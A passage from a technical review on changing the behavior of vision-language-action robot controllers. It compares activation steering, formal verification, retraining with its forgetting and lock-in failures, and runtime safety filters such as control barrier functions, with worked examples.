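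The best evidence for CTRL-STEER comes from a separate set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, where the learned regulator raised mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but cut success to 14.9%. The regulator therefore improved the trade-off between speed and success, though on a narrow range of tasks.

On LIBERO, the learned regulator's gains in success are harder to interpret. With 800 rollouts per condition, the rise from 71.4% to 73.9% is well within chance, and the rise to 76.1% is only just outside it. The second gain came without any increase in speed, so if it is real, the regulator may mainly have learned to help with the task. That is plausible because the researchers rewarded it for completing the task. This reward also makes the method resemble a small retraining job, which someone would have to repeat for every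 new task.

The PID version also has a design problem, because its targets were out of reach. Unsteered runs never reached the height target, which was twice the arm's starting height. If the gap stayed at one meter, the formula would set α to 4.5 on the first step and add 0.5 on each later step. The strength α would reach its limit of 20 on the 32nd step, unless the controller's 20-step horizon reset the sum first. That limit offers little protection, because fixed steering at strength 20 ruined most tasks. The PID version's normal success rate implies that α usually stayed well below 20.

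Feedback also works only if a stronger edit moves the robot in the intended direction. Suppose each unit of α changes the height by g, and a simple regulator adds K times the gap to α at every step. The gap then follows

e(t+1) = (1 − gK)e(t)

If gK is between 0 and 2, the gap shrinks. If g is negative, the gap grows, and the regulator keeps strengthening an edit that has the opposite of its intended effect. The results at strength 20 suggest that g can become negative when the edit is strong. There was also little reason to expect g to be reliably positive, because the PID version clamps all ten neurons at the same value, and the researchers found those neurons by searching for six direction words, including both "up" and "down".

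### The smallest edit that changes a reading

Buurmeijer and colleagues use feedback inside the network. Their observer is a linear probe that takes x, the average of a layer's token vectors, and computes a reading r = wᵀx + b. An engineer chooses a target interval for the reading. The method does nothing while r is inside the interval. If r is below the lower limit m, the method adds

u = (m − r)w / ‖w‖²

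to every token vector, which shifts their average by exactly u. This is the smallest edit that works, because only the part of u that points along w affects the reading. If w = (3, 4) and the reading has to rise by 5, then u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Any other vector that raises the reading by 5 is longer. A fixed push, by contrast, moves every reading by the same amount, so it leaves some outside the interval and pushes others farther than necessary.

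The researchers tested the method on π0.5. They ran 100 simulated rollouts for the wine bottle task and 50 rollouts on a physical arm for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. "Neuron clamping" is Häon and colleagues' earlier method.

| Preferred choice | No edit | Changed prompt | Neuron clamping | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
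| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large improvements, mostly on real hardware. The table also shows that the alternatives were unpredictable. Neuron clamping nearly eliminated the preferred grasp of the wine bottle but worked well for the oven, and changing the prompt made the robot more likely to choose the fork.

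Even with the smallest edit, the arm took the mug by the rim in about a quarter of the runs, which put a gripper finger in the coffee. In the blender and oven tasks, the researchers checked which object the robot handled but not whether it could finish the job. Fifty safe choices out of 50 don't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

For a simple geometric limit, the robot doesn't need an internal edit. In one test, the simulated arm had to lift objects either no more than 10 cm or at least 20 cm. The proposed edit greatly improved compliance, but so did clipping the commanded movement, which needed only a 4 cm safety margin for the lower limit. Neuron clamping met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. Clipping is less useful for the mug, because a limit on movement doesn't specify which part of the mug to hold.

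The method may also work better on some models than others. In the abstract listed by the ICML 2026 conference, Buurmeijer and colleagues say the movement-related features in OpenVLA are hard to separate with a linear probe, unlike those in π0.5. The current version of the paper reports some usable linear information in all four models tested, but the experiments with a moving robot used only π0.5.

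### What the guarantees cover

The formula guarantees that the edited reading lies inside the target interval, but not that the robot does what the reading is supposed to represent. In the mug task, the edited readings met the target by construction, but the arm still grasped the rim in 13 of 50 runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues make this distinction and say that their method does not guarantee safety.

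After an edit, the reading may no longer match the behavior, because the observer learned how the two are related from unedited runs. An edit can change the reading without changing whatever normally causes it, much as holding a match to a thermostat raises its reading without warming the room. Later layers may then respond weakly to the edit or to some other part of it.

Even a perfect observer wouldn't make the feedback loop stable. The balancing robot from the stability calculations computes its correction as u = −0.6h₁ − 0.1h₂, where both features equal the lean x, and without an edit the lean halves at every step. Suppose the observer reads h₁ exactly, and an engineer who wants gentler corrections sets the target interval from −0.1 to 0.1. While the lean is within that range, nothing changes. For a larger lean to the positive side, the edit holds h₁ at 0.1, and the next lean is

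x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.06 − 0.1x(t) = 1.1x(t) − 0.06

A lean below 0.6 still shrinks, but a lean above 0.6 grows until the robot falls. The reading stays inside its interval throughout the fall.

The stability proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which treats layers as time steps, also concerns only the inside of the network. The average gap ē between the desired and actual activations follows

ē(k+1) = A(k)ē(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

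In this equation, k is the layer number, u is the steering vector, A describes how a layer transforms small changes, and w represents the differences between individual inputs. The researchers show that common steering methods leave part of the error in place, and that adding an integral term removes as much of it as steering can reach. The proof requires that no layer amplifies changes by more than some factor M, and that the proportional term alone shrinks the error to at most a fraction q at each layer. It also requires q + Mh to be less than 1, where h is the strength of the integral term.

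The method works well on text, where it reduced the share of toxic outputs from Gemma 2 2B from 4.17% to 0.51%. For a robot, though, the proof does not cover the plant, and it has two other gaps. The error is an average over many prompts, so it can be close to zero while the error on individual inputs is large. The feedback also operates only while the designer computes the steering vectors from recorded data. At run time, the model adds the finished vectors, which do not respond to the current camera image.

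### Suppressing dangerous concepts

Internal edits can also be used for safety. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE-Dict, a system built to stop robots from following dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove.

The researchers first used a vision-language model to list the objects in a robot's training tasks. A language model then wrote instructions that mention each object, and gave each one a harm score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran these instructions through the VLA and recorded the activations of its last decoder layer. For each object, they kept the direction in which the activations varied most. These directions form a dictionary D.

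At run time, SAFE-Dict approximates the current activation h as Dz, where most of the coefficients z are zero. It multiplies each coefficient by its object's harm score and adds up the results. If the total exceeds 0.85, it reduces the coefficients of the harmful concepts by 60% and writes the rebuilt activation back into the network.

On LIBERO tasks that the researchers rewrote to be dangerous, the unprotected model carried out 84.7% of the harmful instructions. A safety prompt reduced this to 41.2%, and SAFE-Dict reduced it to 7.8%. This comparison measures only how often the harmful instructions succeeded, so an edit that disabled the arm would score just as well.

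A separate benchmark of household tasks gives a better idea of how much task success is lost. Overall success fell from 66.5% to 59.2% with SAFE-Dict, and to 29.8% with a safety prompt. Wen and colleagues also report that "safe success", which they define as the share of tasks completed safely, rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. But 72.5% of tasks can't have been completed safely if only 59.2% were completed at all. If the figures are instead the share of completed tasks that were safe, then safe completions rose from about 18% to 43% of all tasks, which is still a substantial gain.

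The dictionary has a more basic weakness, because it contains objects but not actions or spatial relations. "Put the gasoline on the stove" and "take the gasoline off the stove" mention the same objects, so they would probably get similar harm scores. Suppressing "gasoline" could then interfere with a robot removing the hazard. Writing back only the rebuilt activation can also discard information the dictionary doesn't capture, which is how Grant and colleagues' sparse autoencoders stopped some robots from working. Wen and colleagues' pseudocode includes an option to keep that information.

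The system is also sensitive to its settings. A hundredfold cut in the penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero raised the success rate of one set of jailbreak attacks from 6% to 60%.

Wen and colleagues prove a bound on how often SAFE-Dict makes the wrong decision in new situations. The proof assumes that whether a situation is safe depends only on the concepts in the dictionary, so the bound doesn't cover hazards the designers didn't think of. It also covers only the decision to intervene, not what the robot does afterward. The researchers acknowledge that the system handles only anticipated hazards and doesn't address unstable control, perception failures or unexpected physical interactions.

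### What verification tools can prove

Neural-network verification aims for a stronger result, a proof that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range. A verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit.

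In principle, these tools can handle internal edits without new theory, because an edited network is still a network. Adding a fixed vector is the same as changing a layer's constant terms, clamping replaces a neuron's output with a constant, and scaling multiplies some weights. An engineer could also treat the edit's strength as an extra input and seek a single proof that covers every permitted strength.

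The obstacle is size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 verification tools attempted this year. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it was an image classifier, and some of its problems asked only about changing a single pixel. The networks closest to physical control were much smaller:

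| Network or problem | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Image classifier, small changes to pixels | 138 million |
| Small vision transformers, small changes to pixels | 68,000–76,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 |
| Stability of a controller for a simplified quadrotor | 275 |

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the table. The benchmark's designers made those transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. Each tool had 100 seconds to decide whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 could change the classification. Even a proof that the classification could not change would not show how a robot behaves over time.

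Proofs about motion require a model of the plant as well as the network. The usual method, reachability analysis, starts with a range of possible states and calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It repeats this for each step and checks whether the region overlaps any unsafe states.

Small overestimates accumulate and can make a mathematical bound useless. Suppose the balancing robot's lean starts between −0.1 and 0.1. A crude analysis treats the plant and the controller separately, adding up to 0.12 from the plant and up to 0.07 from the controller to put the next lean between −0.19 and 0.19. This ignores the fact that the correction always opposes the lean. After ten steps, the bound is still valid but allows a lean of about 61, when the actual lean is at most 0.0001. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey,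 reports that early tools for verifying learned controllers frequently overestimated the reachable states by large amounts.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this problem by analyzing the plant and the network together. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with between 2 and 12 state variables and at most 50 time steps. The controller meets the safety requirements in eight of these problems, and CLIPPER proved this for six. The proofs took from half a second, for adaptive cruise control, to more than 14 minutes. None of the six tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables. *Closing the Loop* reports that the best existing tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

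*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward calculation with a backward one and reports better performance. The combination eases the scaling problem but doesn't remove it.

If the controller uses a camera, the model of the plant also has to include what the camera will see. One of the competition's benchmarks, based on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, uses a second network to generate the runway images from only the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This makes the problem small enough to analyze, but a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. The requirement also has to be written as a formula, which is easy for "stay within three meters of the center line" but hard for "don't put metal in the blender."

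*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability analysis is practical only for controllers with up to hundreds of neurons, and that directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. Its workaround is to put a small, verified tracking controller beneath the large planner and prove that the combination is safe. Statistical methods scale better than either approach but give weaker assurances. The same paper notes that conformal prediction, a common statistical method, assumes that the data in use resemble the test data, which is often untrue in a feedback loop. An internal edit makes that assumption even less likely to hold if the test data came from the unedited robot.

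## Is retraining a safer way to change the behavior?

Retraining produces a fixed controller that engineers can test as a whole before a robot uses it. This is an advantage over an edit whose strength may vary while the robot runs. But retraining also changes more than intended. It can erase old skills, make a new skill depend on where objects stood in the training data, and make a robot stop responding to instructions. Engineers can miss all of these faults if they test only the new skill.

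### What training changes

A network's weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts them in many small steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a VLA, each step brings the network's commands closer to those in a set of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

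Engineers can adjust every weight or add only a small correction. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W₀.

A permanent steering vector only changes a layer's constant terms, so engineers could test it like any other small weight change. Steering differs from retraining more in how the change is chosen. A person picks a steering direction for its apparent meaning and leaves the later layers as they were. Training selects a change by its effect on the commands across thousands of examples, and adjusts the later layers along with the earlier ones. Steering can also leave far more controllers to test, because ten edits that an operator can switch on and off independently make 1,024 controllers,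 even at a single strength each.

Reinforcement learning also trains the policy on the consequences of its own commands. The balancing robot fell when someone clamped h₁ at 0, because the remaining correction, −0.1h₂, was too weak. If engineers trained the robot with that clamp in place, each fall would reduce the reward, and training would strengthen the weight on h₂ past −0.2, where the lean starts to shrink. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feedback, because it compares the policy's commands with the demonstrator's only in situations that the demonstrator reached.

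### How much closed-loop training helps

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, using a simulated arm that had to put an object in a container. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on up to 64,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, but performance leveled off at about 16,000. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

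The two copies did about equally well under training conditions. With unfamiliar objects and tables, the reinforcement-learning copy did 42.6% better. It also did better when the arm or the objects started in unusual positions, and when the researchers moved the object mid-attempt. The supervised copy carried on despite the error in position, probably because its demonstrations included no recoveries from such errors. In one rollout it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Visual disturbances affected both copies about equally.

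This is the best evidence that retraining can prepare a robot for the results of its new behavior, although it comes from one kind of task in simulation. The reward also did not penalize collisions or excessive force, so a policy could have received the full reward while knocking things over. The resources needed for retraining are another obstacle. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a central trade-off between robustness and the resources needed for online training. Liu and colleagues needed about 42 hours on one high-end graphics processor. On a real robot, someone would also have to supervise the failed attempts.

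### How a robot loses old skills

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on a new task can make it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on physical robot arms running π0.5. The team collected 500 demonstrations for each of five single-arm tasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

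| How they trained | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| One model, all tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| One model, one task after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with old data mixed in | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Training on one task after another left only the last skill intact. The researchers summarize the damage as backward transfer, the average change in a task's score between the moment the model has just learned it and the end of training:

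BWT = average of (final score − score just after learning)

Backward transfer was −81.0 for the single-arm tasks. The first four tasks averaged about 99 just after training and 18 at the end. Five two-armed tasks showed nearly the same pattern, with a backward transfer of −68.6.

The remedy was experience replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the new training. Storing 2% of the data was enough to prevent a loss on average, while storing 0.2% led to an average loss of about 9 points. The stored data also had to appear often enough, since scores on old tasks fell 21 points when only 5% of the training batches came from it. Replay is therefore easy for a company that kept its data, but a customer who adapts someone else's model may not have data for the model's original skills.

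*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results in simulation. Without old data, π0 and GR00T N1.5 lost between 56 and 76 percentage points on earlier tasks. With replay, results ranged from a 7-point gain to an 8-point loss. The "resistance" in the title refers to how little old data these models need compared with small ones. A few steps of further training also restored skills that seemed lost, which suggests that the network still held much of the relevant information. However, a robot would lack those skills until an engineer noticed the loss and retrained it.

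Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train simulated arms on one task after another, without adding any protection for old skills. Across three suites, the average change on earlier tasks ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 1.0. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. They credit the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and learning from the robot's own attempts, and report that forgetting increased significantly when they removed any of the three.

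Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because simulated tasks resemble one another and may overlap with a model's earlier training data. Their physical tests used supervised fine-tuning, so those tests don't show whether Hu and colleagues' recipe would fail on real robot arms.

### Robots that stop listening

Fine-tuning can also weaken a robot's response to instructions. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, trained π0.5 on 80 or 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting the right-hand cup in a box. They then kept the scene unchanged and asked for the left-hand cup. Robots often took the right-hand cup anyway, a failure the researchers call lock-in.

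RETAIN blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to limit forgetting. Across seven tasks, three simulated and four on a physical arm, it succeeded in 131 of 140 attempts with the trained instructions but only 12 of 140 with new ones. Testing only the trained instructions would have missed most of these failures.

The training data is part of the cause. If every demonstration in a scene has the same goal, the instruction adds nothing to what the camera shows, and a network can match the demonstrations just as well by ignoring it. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them. In *PerturBot* (2026), researchers gave a fine-tuned model scenes that allowed two actions, such as pressing a stapler or moving it. The model did the familiar action in 52 of 100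 trials and the requested one in 36.

Training can also damage what the language and vision layers already represent. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a significant loss of earlier knowledge when engineers train a vision-language model to produce continuous movements. Its remedy is to block the action expert's training signal from reaching the vision-language backbone, and to train the backbone on a simplified version of the movements instead. Swann and colleagues found that this kind of insulation also led to more general features, but the insulated models still sometimes ignored instructions that conflicted with patterns in the training data.

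### Memorized positions

A fine-tuned robot may also learn where an object usually is instead of how to find it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects away from their usual places in the LIBERO simulator. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but if it is the meter, as is usual in such simulators, these distances are 20 and 40 cm.

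Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a failure that looks just like one caused by a severe internal edit. The fine-tuned arms reached for memorized positions. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been, and it made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. Grant and colleagues' arm made the same mistake when they injected recorded activations.

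*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under a wider range of changes. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and to 6.6% when the arm's starting pose changed, but only to 70.4% when the layout of objects changed. The last drop looks milder than Zhou and colleagues' result, partly because some layout changes only added distracting objects, which π0 handled well, while moving the target did more harm.

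A changed starting pose is much less likely to make a robot fail with more recent models than it was a year ago, but a shifted camera or rearranged objects can still cause many failures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success under the original conditions and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, but only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. *StellaVLA* (2026) improved on its comparison model by 23.5 points under camera changes but by only 0.1 points under layout changes.

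### Steering and retraining on the same problem

Few robot experiments apply both methods to the same fault. Huang and colleagues come close, because their cure for lock-in has a training part and a run-time part that they also tested separately. The training part penalizes changes to the network's visual encoder, the component that turns images into vectors. The run-time part computes two movements from the same image, one for the new instruction and one for the trained instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

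v = v₋ + w(v₊ − v₋)

Here v₋ and v₊ are the velocities that the action expert predicts for the trained instruction and the new one, and w sets the strength. Even if v₊ still points toward the right-hand cup, it may do so slightly less than v₋, and a large w amplifies that difference. This method is similar to an internal edit, but it changes the action expert's output rather than its hidden activations.

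| Method | A different object | A different place or label |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 9 of 60 | 3 of 80 |
| Protected visual encoder only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| Run-time guidance only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| Both | 55 of 60 | 51 of 80 |

Retraining with a protected encoder solved most of the object problem by itself. When the instruction named a different place, neither the retraining nor the guidance worked alone, but together they succeeded in almost two thirds of the attempts. The guidance apparently depended on a difference between v₊ and v₋ that ordinary fine-tuning had erased. It also required a meaningful instruction, since the arm went back to the left plate it had learned when the researchers misspelled "right plate" as "write plate".

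*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) compares retraining and steering more directly in world action models, relatives of VLAs that also predict how a scene will change. It found two competing signals inside the network, one for the object the instruction named and one for the object the robot was accustomed to handling. Training with an additional objective raised instruction following from 5.1% to 65.1%. Changing either signal at run time, with no training, also improved it substantially. The training had mainly strengthened the existing instruction signal and left its direction almost the same. In this case, retraining and steering used much the same mechanism, and retraining made the change permanent.

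For language models, the best-known comparison is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for making a model work a chosen concept into its answers. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive. AxBench scored each answer on how well it expressed the concept, followed the request and read as fluent text. Because it didn't measure effects on unrelated behavior, the ranking shows which methods reach a target more reliably, but not which do more damage elsewhere.

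### Finding what an update broke

An average score can hide many regressions, which are cases that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. In Zhu and colleagues' single-arm tests, the model trained on all tasks together averaged only 4 points less than the separate models. But it scored 67 points lower on the third task and 40 points higher on the fourth. If the third task were the one that kept a robot away from people, the small change in the average would be misleading.

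The usual way to find regressions is to run the old and new versions on the same scenes and sort the results into four groups: both succeed, both fail, only the new one succeeds, or only the old one succeeds (a regression). If an update raises the number of successes from 90 to 93 out of 100 scenes, it may have fixed three and broken none, or fixed ten and broken seven. Backward transfer is a coarser measure because it compares averages for whole tasks, so it misses regressions that are offset by improvements within the same task.

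Some apparent regressions are due to chance. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in every scene, and an update changes nothing. If the runs are independent, the old version will succeed and the new one fail in about 9% of scenes (0.9 × 0.1). Engineers should also compare two sets of runs of the old version to measure this background rate, then look for regressions beyond it. Using the same random seeds reduces the noise. Repeating each scene many times helps more, since it shows whether the robot has become less reliable in a particular scene.

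Detecting rare regressions requires a lot of testing. If none appears in 300 independent scenes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Engineers therefore keep a permanent set of scenes for dangerous situations and past failures, and require the new version to pass each one.

The same tests work for internal edits. When Jin and colleagues deleted features, they tested the arm only from starting positions where the unedited arm succeeded, so they in effect measured regressions.

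### An update that failed on the road

A software update can pass a manufacturer's checks and still fail in use. In October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to cars in the United States. It then recalled 11,704 vehicles because the update could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking, according to the recall report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

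According to the report, the fault came from a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer. This made the networks that process video run less consistently, which could cause them to report false speeds for other vehicles. The fault is not attributed to retraining. The networks gave bad results because the software around them had changed, so testing the weights alone could have missed the problem.

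Within hours of the first complaints, Tesla began to return cars to earlier software or switch off their collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. It released a corrected version the next day and knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla could recover quickly because it had an earlier version to return to, and a company that retrains a robot can likewise keep the old weights. But switching off automatic braking temporarily left those cars without its protection.

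### Why an old steering vector may not fit the new version

Teams that retrain a controller may want to keep the steering vectors they built for the previous version. These vectors will run without an error as long as the layers have the same size, but they may no longer have the same effect. Adding a small edit αv to the activations h changes the command by roughly α J(h)v, where J(h) is the sensitivity of the command to those activations. After retraining, v is the same, but h and J have changed.

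Two versions can even behave identically until someone switches on an edit. The balancing robot's original controller was

u = −0.6h₁ − 0.1h₂

Suppose retraining swaps the two weights:

u = −0.1h₁ − 0.6h₂

Both features equal the lean x, so both controllers command −0.7x and halve the lean at every step. Comparing the unedited versions would not reveal a regression. But clamping h₂ at 0 is safe in the old version, where the lean still shrinks by 40% a step, and dangerous in the new one, where it grows by 10% a step.

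Real networks probably change less arbitrarily than this. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a copy fine-tuned on DROID by finding which vocabulary tokens lay closest to each neuron's output vector. Nearly all the largest changes involved action tokens, the codes for the robot's movements, and the copy favored a narrower selection of them. Ordinary words changed little. A neuron that engineers chose for its closeness to "slow" might therefore keep that label after an update while promoting different movements. The researchers did not test an edit made for the original model on the fine-tuned copy.

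Some directions do survive training. Khan and colleagues steered a robot's gripper with a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary language model. In the world action models, retraining also mostly preserved the direction of the instruction signal, but it made the signal stronger, so an old edit may then be too strong. For example, if retraining triples a signal and an old edit triples it again, the result is nine times the original.

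Retraining the model can also increase a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, because the autoencoder learned to reconstruct the old activations. After updating the weights, a team should therefore test the autoencoder again without changing any features, then repeat its regression tests with each old edit switched on.

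## Are conventional constraint layers safer?

A constraint layer is usually safer than an internal edit for limits that engineers can state in physical terms, such as a distance, a speed or a force. The layer checks each command after the network has computed it, so its safety argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers don't have to repeat the layer's verification when they change the main controller. An internal edit needs new regression tests whenever the edit or the network's weights change. But the layer relies on its sensors and its model of the machine, and it can't enforce a rule that nobody has turned into a formula.

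### From clipping to barrier functions

The simplest constraint layer is command clipping. If the speed limit is 0.5 m/s and the network outputs 0.8, the layer sends 0.5. Clipping needs no model of the plant, and it worked about as well as an internal edit when Buurmeijer and colleagues used it to keep a simulated arm within height limits. But a fixed limit doesn't change with the situation, and a speed of 0.5 m/s that is harmless in open space is dangerous 10 cm from someone's face.

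A better limit takes stopping distance into account. Suppose a robot approaches a person at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its distance d from the person must satisfy

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If it is 0.2 m from a person at that speed, it hasn't touched them yet, but no command can prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller "safe set" of states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. A useful constraint layer has to keep the robot in the safe set.

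A control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

This lets h shrink quickly when the robot is far from the edge, slowly when it is near, and not at all when it gets there. Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command u₀:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

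Suppose h is the distance between the robot and a keep-out line around the person, and u₁ is the robot's velocity toward that line. Then dh/dt = −u₁, and the rule becomes u₁ ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and h = 0.3 m, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. If the network commands 1 m/s toward the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter sends 0.6 m/s and 0.5 m/s, so it slows only the motion toward the person.

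Buurmeijer and colleagues use the same geometry inside the network to find the smallest edit that keeps a probe's reading within a limit. In contrast, h is a physical distance that a separate sensor can check.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with limits on the actuators. Those limits restrict the choice of α. A robot that follows the rule u₁ = αh must decelerate at αu₁. At 1 m/s with α = 2, that is 2 m/s², so α is too high if the brakes can't slow the robot that quickly.

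### Looking ahead and switching to a backup

A predictive safety filter uses a model of the machine to search for a plan, several steps long, that begins with the network's command and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still. If the filter finds one, it passes the command through. Otherwise it sends the closest command that allows such a plan.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three designs that simplify this search by using a known backup maneuver. One of them, model predictive shielding, checks whether the machine could follow the network for one more step and still complete the maneuver. Another, called gatekeeper, looks for the latest moment the machine could still switch to the maneuver. Such filters can intervene even when the network would have avoided the danger without help, because they test only whether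 the backup maneuver would be safe.

The Simplex architecture makes the switch explicit. A monitor chooses between the main controller and a simple backup controller that engineers trust. In the braking example, the backup applies full braking. Suppose the monitor chooses every tenth of a second while the network holds the robot at 1 m/s. At 0.4 m from the person, the robot would be 0.3 m away at the next decision. It needs 0.25 m to stop, so the monitor leaves the network in control. At 0.3 m, the robot would be only 0.2 m away at the next decision, so the monitor switches to full braking.

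Fighter aircraft already use a layer of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers verified this single backup maneuver in advance, and it works the same way whether a human or a neural network is flying.

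### What the guarantee rests on

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the plant model is right. Suppose a wet floor or a heavy load reduces the robot's braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². It now needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the filter still lets the robot get to 0.25 m from the person at that speed before braking, the robot will hit the person at about 0.7 m/s, even while braking as hard as it can.

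Braking delays and a person's movement also increase the distance the robot needs. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the robot travels another 0.2 m before it starts to slow. If the person walks toward the robot at 1 m/s during the half second it takes to stop, the required distance rises from 0.25 to 0.75 m. Errors in state estimation reduce the margin too, by 10 cm if a camera overestimates the distance by 10 cm.

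The guarantee also requires that a safe command always exists. The balancing robot from the stability calculations can't recover from a lean above 5 because its motors are too weak. A filter that keeps the lean at or below 4 can therefore always find a safe command. Allowing a lean of 6 looks less restrictive, but no safe command exists at that angle. Kim and colleagues make the same point about geometric limits in general.

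Even a stop command is safe only for some machines. A wheeled robot can stand still, but a fixed-wing aircraft in flight can't, and Hobbs and colleagues describe circling at a safe location as the equivalent of stopping.

### Rules that need perception

The rule "no metal in the blender" is hard to express as a barrier function because the filter needs a number that it can compute from its measurements. It can compute the distance between a gripper and a blender, but it needs another component to detect whether the object in the gripper is metal. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to rules of this kind. In its example, an AI assistant corrects its own advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

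Engineers can put a vision-language model in front of the filter to identify dangerous objects. The filter can then calculate the distance between the fork and the blender and keep it above a limit. But the proof now assumes that the model's labels are correct. If the model mistakes the fork for a wooden spoon, the filter will work as designed but won't keep the fork away from the blender.

### Recent filters for VLAs

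Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS this way. A vision-language model identifies the most important obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The system encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses a barrier function to keep them apart. The filter calculation itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds. AEGIS's safety theorem assumes that the model has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects.

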